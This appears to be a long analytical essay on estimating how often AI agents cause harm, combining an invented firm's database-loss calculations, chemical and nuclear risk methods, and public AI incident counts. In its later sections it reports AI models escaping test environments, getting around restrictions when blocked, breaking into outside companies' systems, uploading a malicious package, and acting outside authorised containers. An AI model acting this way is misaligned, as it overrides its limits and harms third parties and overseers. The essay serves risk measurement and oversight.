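1. Fix the initiating event and the unit of exposure. For the firm, the event is an agent issuing a destructive command, before any check, and the unit is a task. Every later number has to match. (With deliberate attacks, the analyst also has to choose between counting attackers and counting attempts, because one attacker may try many times.)
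2. Split the use into classes that differ in supervision or in stakes. The firm needs to separate supervised from unsupervised tasks and, within each, tasks that touch a small database from tasks that touch a large one.
3. Make each factor conditional on the ones before it. The reviewer's miss rate applies to destructive commands, not to everything the reviewer sees. The permission check's failure rate applies to the commands that the reviewer has already missed.
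4. Let capability change a factor only through a stated cause. "The model is more capable" is not a reason to raise m. "Customers removed the reviewer from another 20% of tasks" is a reason, and the firm can check it in its records.

The harm frequency is then a sum over the classes:

F = sum of (N × q × m for each class).

### Version B with all the changes at once

Now suppose version B differs from version A in three ways at once. Use grows sixfold, to 1,200,000 tasks a year, q falls from 0.0001 to 0.00004, and customers leave 40% of tasks unsupervised instead of 20%. The safeguards work as well as before within each class.

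| Version B | Tasks | Destructive commands | m | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 720,000 | 28.8 | 0.05 | 1.44 |
| Unsupervised | 480,000 | 19.2 | 0.5 | 9.60 |
| All | 1,200,000 | 48 | 0.23 | 11.04 |

The average m is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23. As before, the weights are each class's share of destructive commands, which equals its share of tasks here only because q is the same in both classes.

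Version A caused 2.8 losses a year, so version B causes 3.94 times as many. Each part of that ratio has one cause:

| Cause | Factor it changes | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Customers delegate more work | N | 6 |
| The agent issues a destructive command on fewer tasks | q | 0.4 |
| Customers leave more tasks without a reviewer | Average m, through the class shares | 1.64 |
| None found | m within each class | 1 |

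Multiplying the ratios gives 6 × 0.4 × 1.64 = 3.94. Their order makes no difference, whereas the percentage-point effects of better rates and a harder task mix did depend on which came first. But if q differed between supervised and unsupervised tasks, moving work from one class to the other would change the average q as well as the average m. The firm would then have to go back to the class table to see what caused each change.

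The last row of the table is an assumption that the firm should test. Its reviewers now face 4.5 times as many supervised tasks, and if the overload makes them miss more commands, m for supervised tasks has to rise.

Version B is two and a half times as reliable as version A on each task, which is a real improvement, but it is far from enough to offset the other changes. To keep losses at 2.8 a year with version B's use and supervision, q would have to be

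2.8 / (1,200,000 × 0.23) = 0.00001,

or about one task in 100,000. Version B goes wrong on one in 25,000.

Splitting by stakes can change the answer as much as splitting by supervision. Suppose that customers are more careful with large databases, so that 20% of supervised tasks touch one but only 5% of unsupervised tasks do. Large databases then account for 168,000 tasks, or 14% of the total. Taking 14% of the 11.04 losses gives about 1.5 large databases lost a year. Class by class, the calculation is

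Supervised: 144,000 × 0.00004 × 0.05 = 0.29

Unsupervised: 24,000 × 0.00004 × 0.5 = 0.48

and the total is 0.77, half of the first estimate. The shortcut applied the average m of 0.23 to work that customers mostly supervise.

### How the same effect gets in twice

Suppose that the firm's incident team reports 11.04 losses a year under version B. A forecaster elsewhere in the firm knows that adoption has grown sixfold, and multiplies:

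11.04 × 6 = 66 losses a year.

The 11.04 losses already come from 1,200,000 tasks, so multiplying them by six counts the growth twice. The factor of six applies to version A's 2.8 losses, which would have risen to 16.8 if only adoption had changed.

The forecast of 11.04 losses already accounts for greater autonomy, because 9.6 of them come from tasks that nobody supervises. Another analyst might miss this and multiply 11.04 by 1.64 to adjust for autonomy, which gives 18. Both analysts' ratios are correct, but the 11.04 already includes their effects, so applying both would raise the forecast to 109 losses a year, almost ten times the right answer.

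Double counting can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose that version A's logs record a destructive command only if it runs. For supervised tasks the logs show 0.8 such commands a year, all of which have already passed approval, meaning the reviewer and the permission check together. An analyst who mistakes this figure for the initiating-event frequency will apply approval's 5% miss rate to it:

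0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 losses a year.

That is a twentieth of the correct figure, because the calculation counts the safeguards' effect twice. The same mistake on unsupervised tasks would cut the estimate there from 2.0 losses to 1.0, and the firm's estimated total would fall from 2.8 to 1.04.

Someone trying to avoid double counting can make the opposite mistake and leave an effect out. If the firm updated N and q for version B but kept the old average m of 0.14, it would forecast 48 × 0.14 = 6.7 losses a year, about 40% too few.

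Labeling each number with the steps it already accounts for helps more than checking units, which would not catch any of these errors because every result is still in losses per year. The 0.8 would be labeled "per year, supervised tasks, after approval", so readers could see that it already reflects the miss rate of approval and that they should not multiply by that rate again.

### Enabling conditions and conditional modifiers

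Chemical engineers have argued about such errors for years, because one of their standard methods, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), has the same structure as F = λ × m. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs each year, and multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each independent layer of protection, such as a relief valve. Companies developed LOPA in the 1990s, and a textbook followed in 2001. Its principal authors, William Bridges and Art Dowell, have since criticized how people use the method. In *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) think engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses.

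Many companies add two further kinds of factor. An enabling condition is a state that must hold for the accident to start, such as freezing weather. A conditional modifier usually concerns what follows a release of dangerous material, such as the probability that a vapour ignites or that somebody is nearby. Guidelines on both from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) require an enabling condition to be a probability, so that multiplying it by the initiating frequency still gives a number of times per year. According to Bridges and colleagues, analysts often enter a second frequency instead, which gives a result in "per year squared".

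A factor can have the right unit but the wrong value. In one of Bridges and colleagues' examples, electric heating keeps a water pipe from freezing. The heating loses power once a year, and Houston has about seven freezing days a year, so the probability of freezing weather on a random day is 0.02. If power failures are independent of the weather, the pipe freezes 0.02 times a year. But cold weather can cause power failures. If it caused all of them, the pipe would freeze once a year, fifty times as often. The calculation needs the probability of freezing weather given a power failure, which a climate record doesn't contain.

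The invented firm could make the same mistake with its reviewers. Suppose they are unavailable 2% of the time, mostly during outages. Claude Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions mostly when something blocked its work. If the firm's agents behave similarly, many destructive commands will come during outages, and the probability that no reviewer is available when a destructive command arrives could be far higher than 2%.

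The modifier also has to match the event the analyst counted. AIChE describes a small building where a large enough nitrogen leak could displace enough oxygen to suffocate someone. The analyst can count all leaks and multiply by the fraction that would make the air dangerous, or count only leaks above the dangerous size and use no modifier. If there are two leaks a year and one in ten is large enough, either approach gives 0.2 dangerous leaks a year. An analyst who counted only the large leaks and also applied the modifier would get 0.02. Applying a 5% miss rate to commands that have already passed approval is the same error.

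Double counting is harder to notice when the definition of severity already includes a probability. Some companies grade an accident by how much material escapes and in what condition, and their grades already allow for the chances of ignition, of someone being present and of a death. Multiplying by those probabilities again understates the risk. Other companies grade accidents by deaths, and they overstate the risk if they leave those probabilities out. Similarly, if the firm's average rebuilding time of 34.5 hours already includes databases that customers restored quickly from a backup, the firm must not also multiply F by the probability that no backup exists.

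### Should analysts use these factors at all?

In *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, Chastain, who worked at Eastman Chemical, calls these some of the most contentious factors in the method. Chastain thought that they allow more accurate estimates of the risk to people, but that misuse can make the estimates grossly wrong. AIChE also argues for using them with care in its guidelines. Assuming that every release ignites is easiest, but it can significantly overstate the risk, and it treats a release that would almost certainly ignite the same as one that probably would not.

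Bridges and Dowell opposed publishing those guidelines. In *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write that the two lost the argument because many steering committee members already used the factors at their own companies. Bridges then joined the committee that wrote the book, mainly to add warnings. The critics' main objection is that nobody tests these numbers. A plant inspects its relief valves on a schedule, but it seldom checks whether people still spend as little time near a tank as the analyst assumed. The critics have yet to find an operating company that properly tracks changes in these factors.

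They also object that people often go to the scene because something is going wrong. In at least one accident, a problem at shift change drew operators, mechanics, foremen and an engineer from two shifts into the danger zone. The share of the day when an area is normally occupied is therefore a poor guide to how many people will be there during an accident. As with the frozen pipe, the error is using an unconditional probability where a conditional one is needed.

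The factor they consider most dangerous is "time at risk". In their example, an eight-hour chemical reaction can run away if cooling fails during a critical two-hour period. If the plant runs batches back to back, it is in the critical period a quarter of the time, so an analyst may multiply the frequency of cooling failures by 0.25. That is correct only if operators notice a failure at once. A cooling system that fails unnoticed in the first hour will still be broken when the critical period begins. If failures happen 0.1 times a year and always go unnoticed, the plant faces 0.1 runaway reactions a year, not 0.025. AIChE's guidelines likewise allow the factor only when the plant can detect and correct hidden failures before the critical period.

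The same applies to a monitor that crashes unnoticed while an agent is working on test data. If the agent spends a quarter of its time on production data, the firm can divide the crash frequency by four only if it checks that the monitor is running each time the agent switches to production data.

Bridges and colleagues support their case with a review of about 200 scenarios at one large client. About 90% of the time, the client had misused the probability of vessel rupture and the probability that someone was present, and it had misused time at risk essentially every time. It relied on these factors because it could not otherwise meet its target of at most one single-death accident in 100,000 years. An AI developer that had committed to a very low harm frequency would face the same temptation to keep multiplying by factors below 1 until the result met the target.

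The percentages come from consultants who applied their own rules to one company, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. But *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), an earlier report for Britain's workplace-safety regulator, found some of the same problems elsewhere. It examined seven companies' studies of overfilled fuel tanks after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Some studies handled the dependence between initiating events and protection layers inconsistently, and some used conflicting arguments for their modifiers. Others split an initiating event into several errors and multiplied the probabilities as if the errors were independent, which could have made the event look unrealistically rare. The review relied only on the documents, so it could not measure how inaccurate the results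 were.

The invented firm cannot fully adopt the critics' position, because a calculation that ignored supervision would hide the fact that unsupervised tasks cause 87% of version B's losses. But it can adopt their test and use a factor only if it can confirm the number and will notice when it changes. The share of tasks with a reviewer passes this test if the software logs every approval. A guess that customers would stop half of all bad commands because they "usually keep an eye on things" fails, so the firm should leave it out of the calculation.

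### One cause that changes two terms

Some causes change two terms, so limiting each cause to one term would be simple but inaccurate. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2017), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers broken components that make an accident more likely to start and also leave the plant less able to respond, such as a service water pump. Service water cools other equipment, so losing the whole system can force the reactor to shut down. Safety systems may also need that water when the reactor shuts down for another reason.

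Suppose that a plant has two such pumps and needs only one. Each fails 0.1 times a year and is out of service 1% of the time. The plant loses service water when one pump fails while the other is out, which happens

2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year.

If one pump is already broken, the plant loses service water whenever the other fails, which happens 0.1 times a year, so the initiating-event frequency is fifty times higher than before. For this kind of failure, the NRC has analysts mark the broken pump as unavailable and switch off its entry as a possible initiating failure, so that the model can't count it as failing again.

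The broken pump also weakens the response to other shutdowns. With invented probabilities of core damage, the year looks like this:

| Path to core damage | Both pumps working | One pump broken |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of service water | 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002 | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 |
| Other shutdowns | 1 × 0.00001 = 0.00001 | 1 × 0.00003 = 0.00003 |
| Total per year | 0.000012 | 0.00013 |

The calculation should include both the fiftyfold rise in frequency on the first path and the tripling of the conditional probability on the second. An analyst who also tripled the probability on the first path would count the broken pump twice, because whether one pump was already broken no longer matters once the plant has lost all its service water.

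The figures in the table are yearly rates. If the plant repairs the pump in ten days, the added probability of core damage is (0.00013 − 0.000012) × 10/365, or about 3 in a million.

The handbook has a different rule for a pump that breaks and is then needed during an actual shutdown. Analysts calculate the probability of core damage from that shutdown with the pump broken. They also calculate how much the broken pump raised the probability of core damage over the whole time it was out of service. Both results include the pump's failure, so the analysts record only the higher one.

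The NRC's method for estimating human error multiplies a basic error probability by factors for eight conditions, including stress, complexity and the quality of written procedures. Poor procedures also make a job more complex, but under the handbook an analyst may adjust only the factor for procedures in that case. If the basic probability is 0.001 and the factors are 5 for poor procedures and 2 for complexity, the correct result is 0.005, while adjusting both would give 0.01.

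An analyst may adjust two terms for the pump but only one factor for the poor procedures, because the pump's effects are separable. Even if the plant gave its safety systems their own water supply, a loss of service water would still be fifty times more frequent than before. By contrast, nobody could remove the complexity that poor procedures create without fixing the procedures.

The firm can ask the same question about its own numbers. When growth in use overloads the reviewers, hiring more of them would end the overload but leave the extra destructive commands, so the firm should count both effects. But "greater autonomy" and "fewer approvals" may both describe customers removing the reviewer from a task. If putting the reviewer back would reverse both, the firm should enter the change once, in m.

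Shared causes can also make two safeguards fail together. Suppose the firm adds a second reviewer, who also misses one destructive command in ten. The two together miss one in a hundred only if their errors are independent. The NRC warns that people who share a mistaken picture of a situation tend to repeat each other's errors, though the passage of time, a different location, different people or new information can break the pattern. Bridges and colleagues write that in layer of protection analysis, an analyst may not count the same work group twice in one scenario. If the firm's second reviewer reads the same misleading summary as the first and misses half of what the first one missed, the pair will miss one command in twenty.

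### When the next model's capability is uncertain

The firm may need a forecast before it knows how capable its next model will be. Suppose it thinks the model is equally likely to turn out like version A or version B, with that version's use and supervision.

| | N | λ | m | Losses per task | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like version A | 200,000 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.000014 | 2.8 |
| Like version B | 1,200,000 | 48 | 0.23 | 0.0000092 | 11.04 |
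| Mean | 700,000 | 34 | 0.185 | 0.0000116 | 6.92 |

The expected number of losses is the mean of the last column, 6.92 a year. Averaging the inputs before multiplying them gives a different result. The mean λ times the mean m is 34 × 0.185 = 6.29, which is too low, while the mean N times the mean losses per task is 700,000 × 0.0000116 = 8.12, which is too high.

Covariance accounts for both gaps. It measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. For λ and m, it is the mean of

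(λ − mean λ) × (m − mean m).

Multiplying out the brackets and averaging shows that this equals the mean of λ × m, minus the mean λ times the mean m. Since λ × m is F,

mean F = mean λ × mean m + covariance of λ and m.

If the model is like version A, λ is 14 below its mean and m is 0.045 below its mean. If it is like version B, both are above their means by the same amounts. The product of the two deviations is 0.63 in either case, so the covariance is 0.63. Adding this to the product of the means, 6.29, gives 6.92 as the mean of λm.

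The same formula holds for N and the losses per task, but here the losses per task are lower when N is higher. With version B, N is 500,000 above its mean and the losses per task are 0.0000024 below theirs. With version A, both differences are reversed. The covariance is therefore −1.2, and 8.12 − 1.2 = 6.92.

Averaging first can thus push a forecast in either direction, depending on how the analyst groups the factors. Averaging N, q and m separately and then multiplying all three would give 9.07, which is 31% too high. The gap also depends on how unsure the firm is. If the probability that the model is like version B is p, the covariance of λ and m is

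p × (1 − p) × 28 × 0.09,

where 28 and 0.09 are the differences in λ and m between the two versions. It is largest when p is one half, and it disappears once the firm knows which model it will have.

Covariance also explains why averaging m over tasks gave too low a figure when unsupervised runs were longer. In that calculation, the tasks with the highest q also had the highest m. Multiplying the two averages gave 6.0 losses a year, which left out the 4.3 due to the covariance between q and m across tasks.

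Nuclear and space analysts meet the same problem when several failure probabilities depend on one uncertain number. *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis* (Collier and Reistle, 2024) works through a case where two similar parts both have to fail. Each part's failure probability is uncertain, with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.016. Multiplying the means gives 0.01, which is correct if the uncertainties about the two parts are independent. But if both parts have the same unknown probability, the chance that both fail is that probability squared, and the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, or 0.01 + 0.016 = 0.026. In that case, multiplying the means gives a result that is too low by a factor of 2.6.

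The effect on nuclear risk estimates is often small. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, reports that the effect raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several reactor models. It can be much larger where the main accidents require several similar parts to fail together, such as valves that rupture at the same time, and it grows with the uncertainty in the parts' shared failure probability. For pairs of parts whose failure probability is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, EPRI found that the effect stays below 10% as long as such pairs contribute less than about 18% of the total risk. If the uncertainty is a factor of ten, the limit is about 2%.

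Those limits are not reassuring for AI, because the firm's estimate has only two classes of task and capability affects every factor in both. A reactor model adds up many accident sequences, and many of those do not use the same uncertain number twice. Bridges and colleagues also point out that failure rates in a chemical plant probably rise and fall together, since they all depend on how well the company manages its equipment and staff. A firm that neglected its agents' instructions might also neglect its reviewers' training, which would raise both q and m.

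The remedy is to calculate F for each possible level of capability and then average the results. With more than a few levels, the firm can use simulation, as EPRI recommends for numbers that share a source. In each trial the computer draws one level of capability, sets N, q and m in every class to the values that go with it, and calculates F. The mean over many trials is the expected number of losses, with every covariance included. The individual results are also worth keeping, because a firm that plans for the average of 6.92 losses a year will expect too many or too few, whichever model arrives.

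## How to estimate event rates while use is growing

The invented firm's calculations have so far started from known values of q and m. A real firm has to estimate them from past events, usually only a few, and often from a period in which use was changing. Suppose the firm lost three databases in a year with version A, over 200,000 tasks, and 11 in a year with version B, over 1,200,000 tasks. Losses nearly quadrupled, but the rate, which is the number of events divided by exposure, fell:

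Version A: 3 / 200,000 = 1.5 losses per 100,000 tasks

Version B: 11 / 1,200,000 = 0.92 losses per 100,000 tasks

Customers lost more databases, and the firm should care about that, but the higher count is not evidence that the risk per task had risen.

### Intervals for small counts

With so few losses, chance alone could explain the fall in the rate. If losses occur independently and at a constant rate per task, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The exact 95% interval for three losses runs from 0.62 to 8.77 expected losses. Three or more losses would occur 2.5% of the time if the true expectation were at the lower limit, as would three or fewer if it were at the upper limit. Dividing both limits by 200,000 tasks gives 0.3 to 4.4 losses per 100,000 tasks. For version B's 11 losses, the limits are 5.49 and 19.68, or 0.5 to 1.6 per 100,000 tasks.

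The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether the rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. Version A did one-seventh of all the tasks. If both versions had the same rate, version A would be expected to account for about 2 of the 14 losses, and it would account for 3 or more about 32% of the time by chance. So the firm can't yet tell its managers that version B is safer per task.

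A year with no losses also leaves the rate uncertain. If the expected number of losses is μ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which drops to 5% when μ is about 3. This gives the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% bound on the rate after zero events at about 3 divided by exposure. For 200,000 tasks, the bound is about 1.5 per 100,000, the same rate the firm estimated from its three losses.

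### Three break-ins in 141,006 runs

Anthropic published the ingredients of a real estimate in July 2026. It tests models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 runs where Claude could have obtained internet access, staff found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. That is

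3 / 141,006 = 2.1 per 100,000 runs,

with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 6.2.

The interval accounts for chance but not for uncertainty about what counts as an event. In one incident, four separate runs attacked the same company because its web address matched the name of the exercise's fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Counting runs instead of incidents gives six events, or 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval of 1.6 to 9.3. That interval is too narrow because the Poisson formula treats the four runs against one company as independent, though they had the same cause.

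The denominator is just as uncertain. Anthropic says only that Claude could have had internet access in these runs, while thezvi assumed that it did. If one run in ten had a working connection, the rate among those runs would be 21 per 100,000. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 did provide internet access, and unsanctioned actions in that test were about 10,000 times as frequent per run as break-ins were in Anthropic's scan. The tasks and the definition of an event also differed, so access explains only part of the gap.

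Outsiders also cannot turn the figure of three incidents in 141,006 runs into a rate per year or per model. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered questions about which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered. The three incidents involved three different models. Only the newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging, but one incident per model is weak evidence of which model is safest.

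In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. The incident was in a set of transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed entirely. Dividing 4 by the original 141,006 runs would therefore count the new incident but leave out the set of runs it came from. If the missed set contained 20,000 runs, the combined rate would be 2.5 per 100,000. If it contained more than about 47,000, the combined rate would be lower than the original 2.1.

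Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Four in 481 million is 0.8 per 100 million, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.1. This rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first estimate, mainly because the new total includes training environments, non-cyber evaluations and logs from subagents, many of which may have offered no way to reach the internet.

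### From cyber evaluations to ordinary use

Multiplying 2.1 per 100,000 by the invented firm's 200,000 tasks would give about four break-ins a year by agents that nobody had asked to attack anything. A capture-the-flag prompt, by contrast, tells the agent to attack, which raises q. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. The length of the runs and the wording of the prompts also raise q. The seven runs behind the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access and did not state which systems were off limits.

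The evaluations also raise m, because the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three and auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two. Three incidents are a very small sample, since a safeguard that missed 63% of such attacks would still block all three 5% of the time.

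Reweighting the task mix can't correct the estimate, because the evaluations contain no ordinary tasks. The firm has to measure its agents' event rate on its own customers' work.

### What the public databases count

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks AI incidents partly with the AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and near harms from deployed AI. Human editors decide what to include. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If AI use grew about tenfold over the same period, as Epoch AI's estimate for tokens suggests, incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80%. I wouldn't put much weight on that estimate, because many entries concern deepfake scams or robotaxi collisions, for which tokens are a poor measure of exposure.

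There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet. Editors number entries in the order they add them, and the numbers rose from 1361 at the end of January to 1828 in mid-November, which suggests that they added 467 entries. The pace increased. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and later roundups cover 108 for the next three months, 109 for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July.

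But an entry's number reflects when an editor added it, not when the harm occurred. The May to July batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against using clusters in that batch to measure how often harm occurred, and gives Kosovo as an example. After seeing reports of manipulated election videos there, he searched past local coverage for older cases. At least 15 of the batch's 148 entries concern Kosovo, which is more than a third of the increase over the previous batch.

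The entries also differ enormously in size, though each adds one to the total. One covers a scammer who used a fake image of a missing puppy to get a couple to pay a vet's bill. Another covers Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

The other source, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, collects news stories automatically in many languages, so its totals are much higher. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. By 10 November the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. The total can also go down. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September, but about 17,048 on a page whose newest entry was from 16 September. The monitor therefore grew by about 1,300 or 1,900 entries in the following eight weeks, depending on the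 starting total.

Some of that growth can occur without new harm. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* lists the publication of a company's risk report as a hazard, on the grounds that the model it describes could plausibly cause harm. A company can therefore add to the count by publishing more about its risks. Other entries from November 2026 cover Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast of job losses in Germany. News coverage can also cause an event to be recorded under a later date. An entry dated 10 November concerns Australia's plan for an AI regulator and counts as an incident because an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June.

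Some researchers build further statistics on these records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database, so it isn't an independent check on the count. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to derive probabilities from incident news, such as how often a type of system appears with a particular hazard. These probabilities describe reported incidents and can't show how often the system causes harm per use, because journalists don't report the uses that went well.

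Few sources convert incident counts into rates. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but a month with many product launches would lower that share even if the number of incidents stayed the same. Stanford HAI's survey with McKinsey comes closer to a rate. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that reported any, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. These figures measure incidents per organisation, so they could have risen because each organisation used AI much more.

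Developers' own counts have the same problem. Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but without the number of active accounts, we can't tell whether the ban rate was high or low.

### When people get better at noticing

If people notice and record a share d of all events, then

recorded events = N × (true rate) × d.

Suppose a firm has 12 losses every year but notices a quarter of them in one year and three-quarters in the next. Its recorded losses will rise from 3 to 9.

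Anthropic's break-ins went undetected for months (d = 0). The company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and the first two affected organisations it contacted had not noticed anything. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. A chart of incidents by discovery date would show an outbreak in late July, although the earliest happened in April.

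Better detection tools can also increase the number of reports a company files, even if its users behave exactly as before. Of the 15,079 child-exploitation reports that Anthropic sent to the US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, 2,018 came from a classifier that recognises material missing from lists of known images.

Anthropic's new monitoring will complicate comparisons further. A classifier now checks evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Recorded attempts may rise while completed break-ins fall, even if the models' behaviour stays the same. An analyst has to track the same kind of event over time and, where possible, run the new detector over old records. The search of 481 million transcripts did something similar. An analyst can also estimate d directly by planting known events and measuring the share that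 people catch, as in the study where a vendor slipped dangerous commands into permission prompts.

### Exposure that nobody counted

Analysts can miss exposure as easily as events. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that about 133 million exchanges with contractors on its human feedback platforms had run without the company's biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access between May 2025 and April 2026. The company's February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An analyst relying on that report would have set N to zero for this traffic.

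The error depends on whether the analyst is missing the platform's traffic, its events, or both. An analyst who leaves out both may get the right rate for everything else, but the yearly total F will be too low. The rate will be too high if the analyst counts the events but not the traffic, and too low if the analyst counts the traffic but cannot see its events. Here the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged messages, so a lack of alerts was no evidence that nothing had happened.

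Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts and had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

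By the rule of three, zero events in 133 million exchanges gives an upper bound of about 2.3 per 100 million exchanges. This bound is too reassuring, because one determined person might send hundreds of messages. People are a better unit, and 3 / 50,000 gives an upper bound of 6 per 100,000 people. The sample of red-teaming transcripts weakens the result further. If staff drew the 30 transcripts from the 378, as many as 35 of the 378 could have been real misuse and the sample would still have had about a 5% chance of containing none. This is plausible, because Anthropic writes that a threat actor could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Both bounds also assume that Sonnet 5 flagged every dangerous conversation.

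### Projecting next year's exposure

Once the firm has a rate, it still needs next year's number of tasks. Suppose that use grows steadily by 16% a month, which is sixfold a year, and that version A's 200,000 tasks follow this pattern. Customers then ran about 6,400 tasks in January and 33,300 in December. With the observed rate of 1.5 losses per 100,000 tasks, the forecast depends on which figure the firm carries forward:

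| Assumption for next year | Tasks | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Same total as last year | 200,000 | 3 |
| Every month like last December | 400,000 | 6 |
| Growth continues at 16% a month | 1,200,000 | 18 |

Last year's total is too low even if growth stops on 31 December, because use by then is twice the year's average. Multiplying December's figure by 12 corrects for that but doesn't account for further growth. The last row already includes the growth in use, so the firm should not adjust for it again.

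Growth may slow, so 400,000 to 1,200,000 tasks is a sensible range. The loss rate is more uncertain. Three losses are compatible with a rate of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000 tasks, so even if the firm knew customers would run 1,200,000 tasks, the expected number of losses could be from about 4 to 53. Another year of data on losses would help more than a better growth forecast, provided the model and its supervision stay the same during that year.

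Fast growth also increases the error caused by reporting delays. Anthropic's January break-in came to light only in August. If the invented firm's losses take three months to surface, an estimate made on 31 December will include none from October to December. Those months would contain 25% of the year's tasks if use were steady, but they contain 43% with sixfold growth. Dividing the known losses by the whole year's tasks would therefore give a rate 43% too low. The firm can avoid this by counting both losses and tasks only through September.

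### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders could make these estimates if developers published a small table for each model and period. For version B it might look like this:

| Class | Tasks | Destructive commands | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 720,000 | 29 | 1 |
| Unsupervised | 480,000 | 19 | 10 |

Anyone could then calculate q as 48 / 1,200,000, or 0.00004, and m as 1 in 29 for supervised tasks and 10 in 19 for unsupervised ones. The supervised estimate is weak, because one failure in 29 is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. To measure that safeguard properly, the developer would need to pool several periods or plant test commands. Splitting the classes further by stakes would show whether the losses involved large databases, but would make the counts even smaller.

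The table would need notes defining a task and an initiating event, and stating which model version was running, when each event occurred, and when someone found it. The developer would also have to state what share of the traffic it monitored, when the monitoring changed, and which platforms it left out. Anthropic has published some of this information for its cyber evaluations, but Casar says it did not answer his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. METR's agreement with Anthropic includes interviews with staff and transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, so METR may be able to check the number of runs as well as the number of break-ins.
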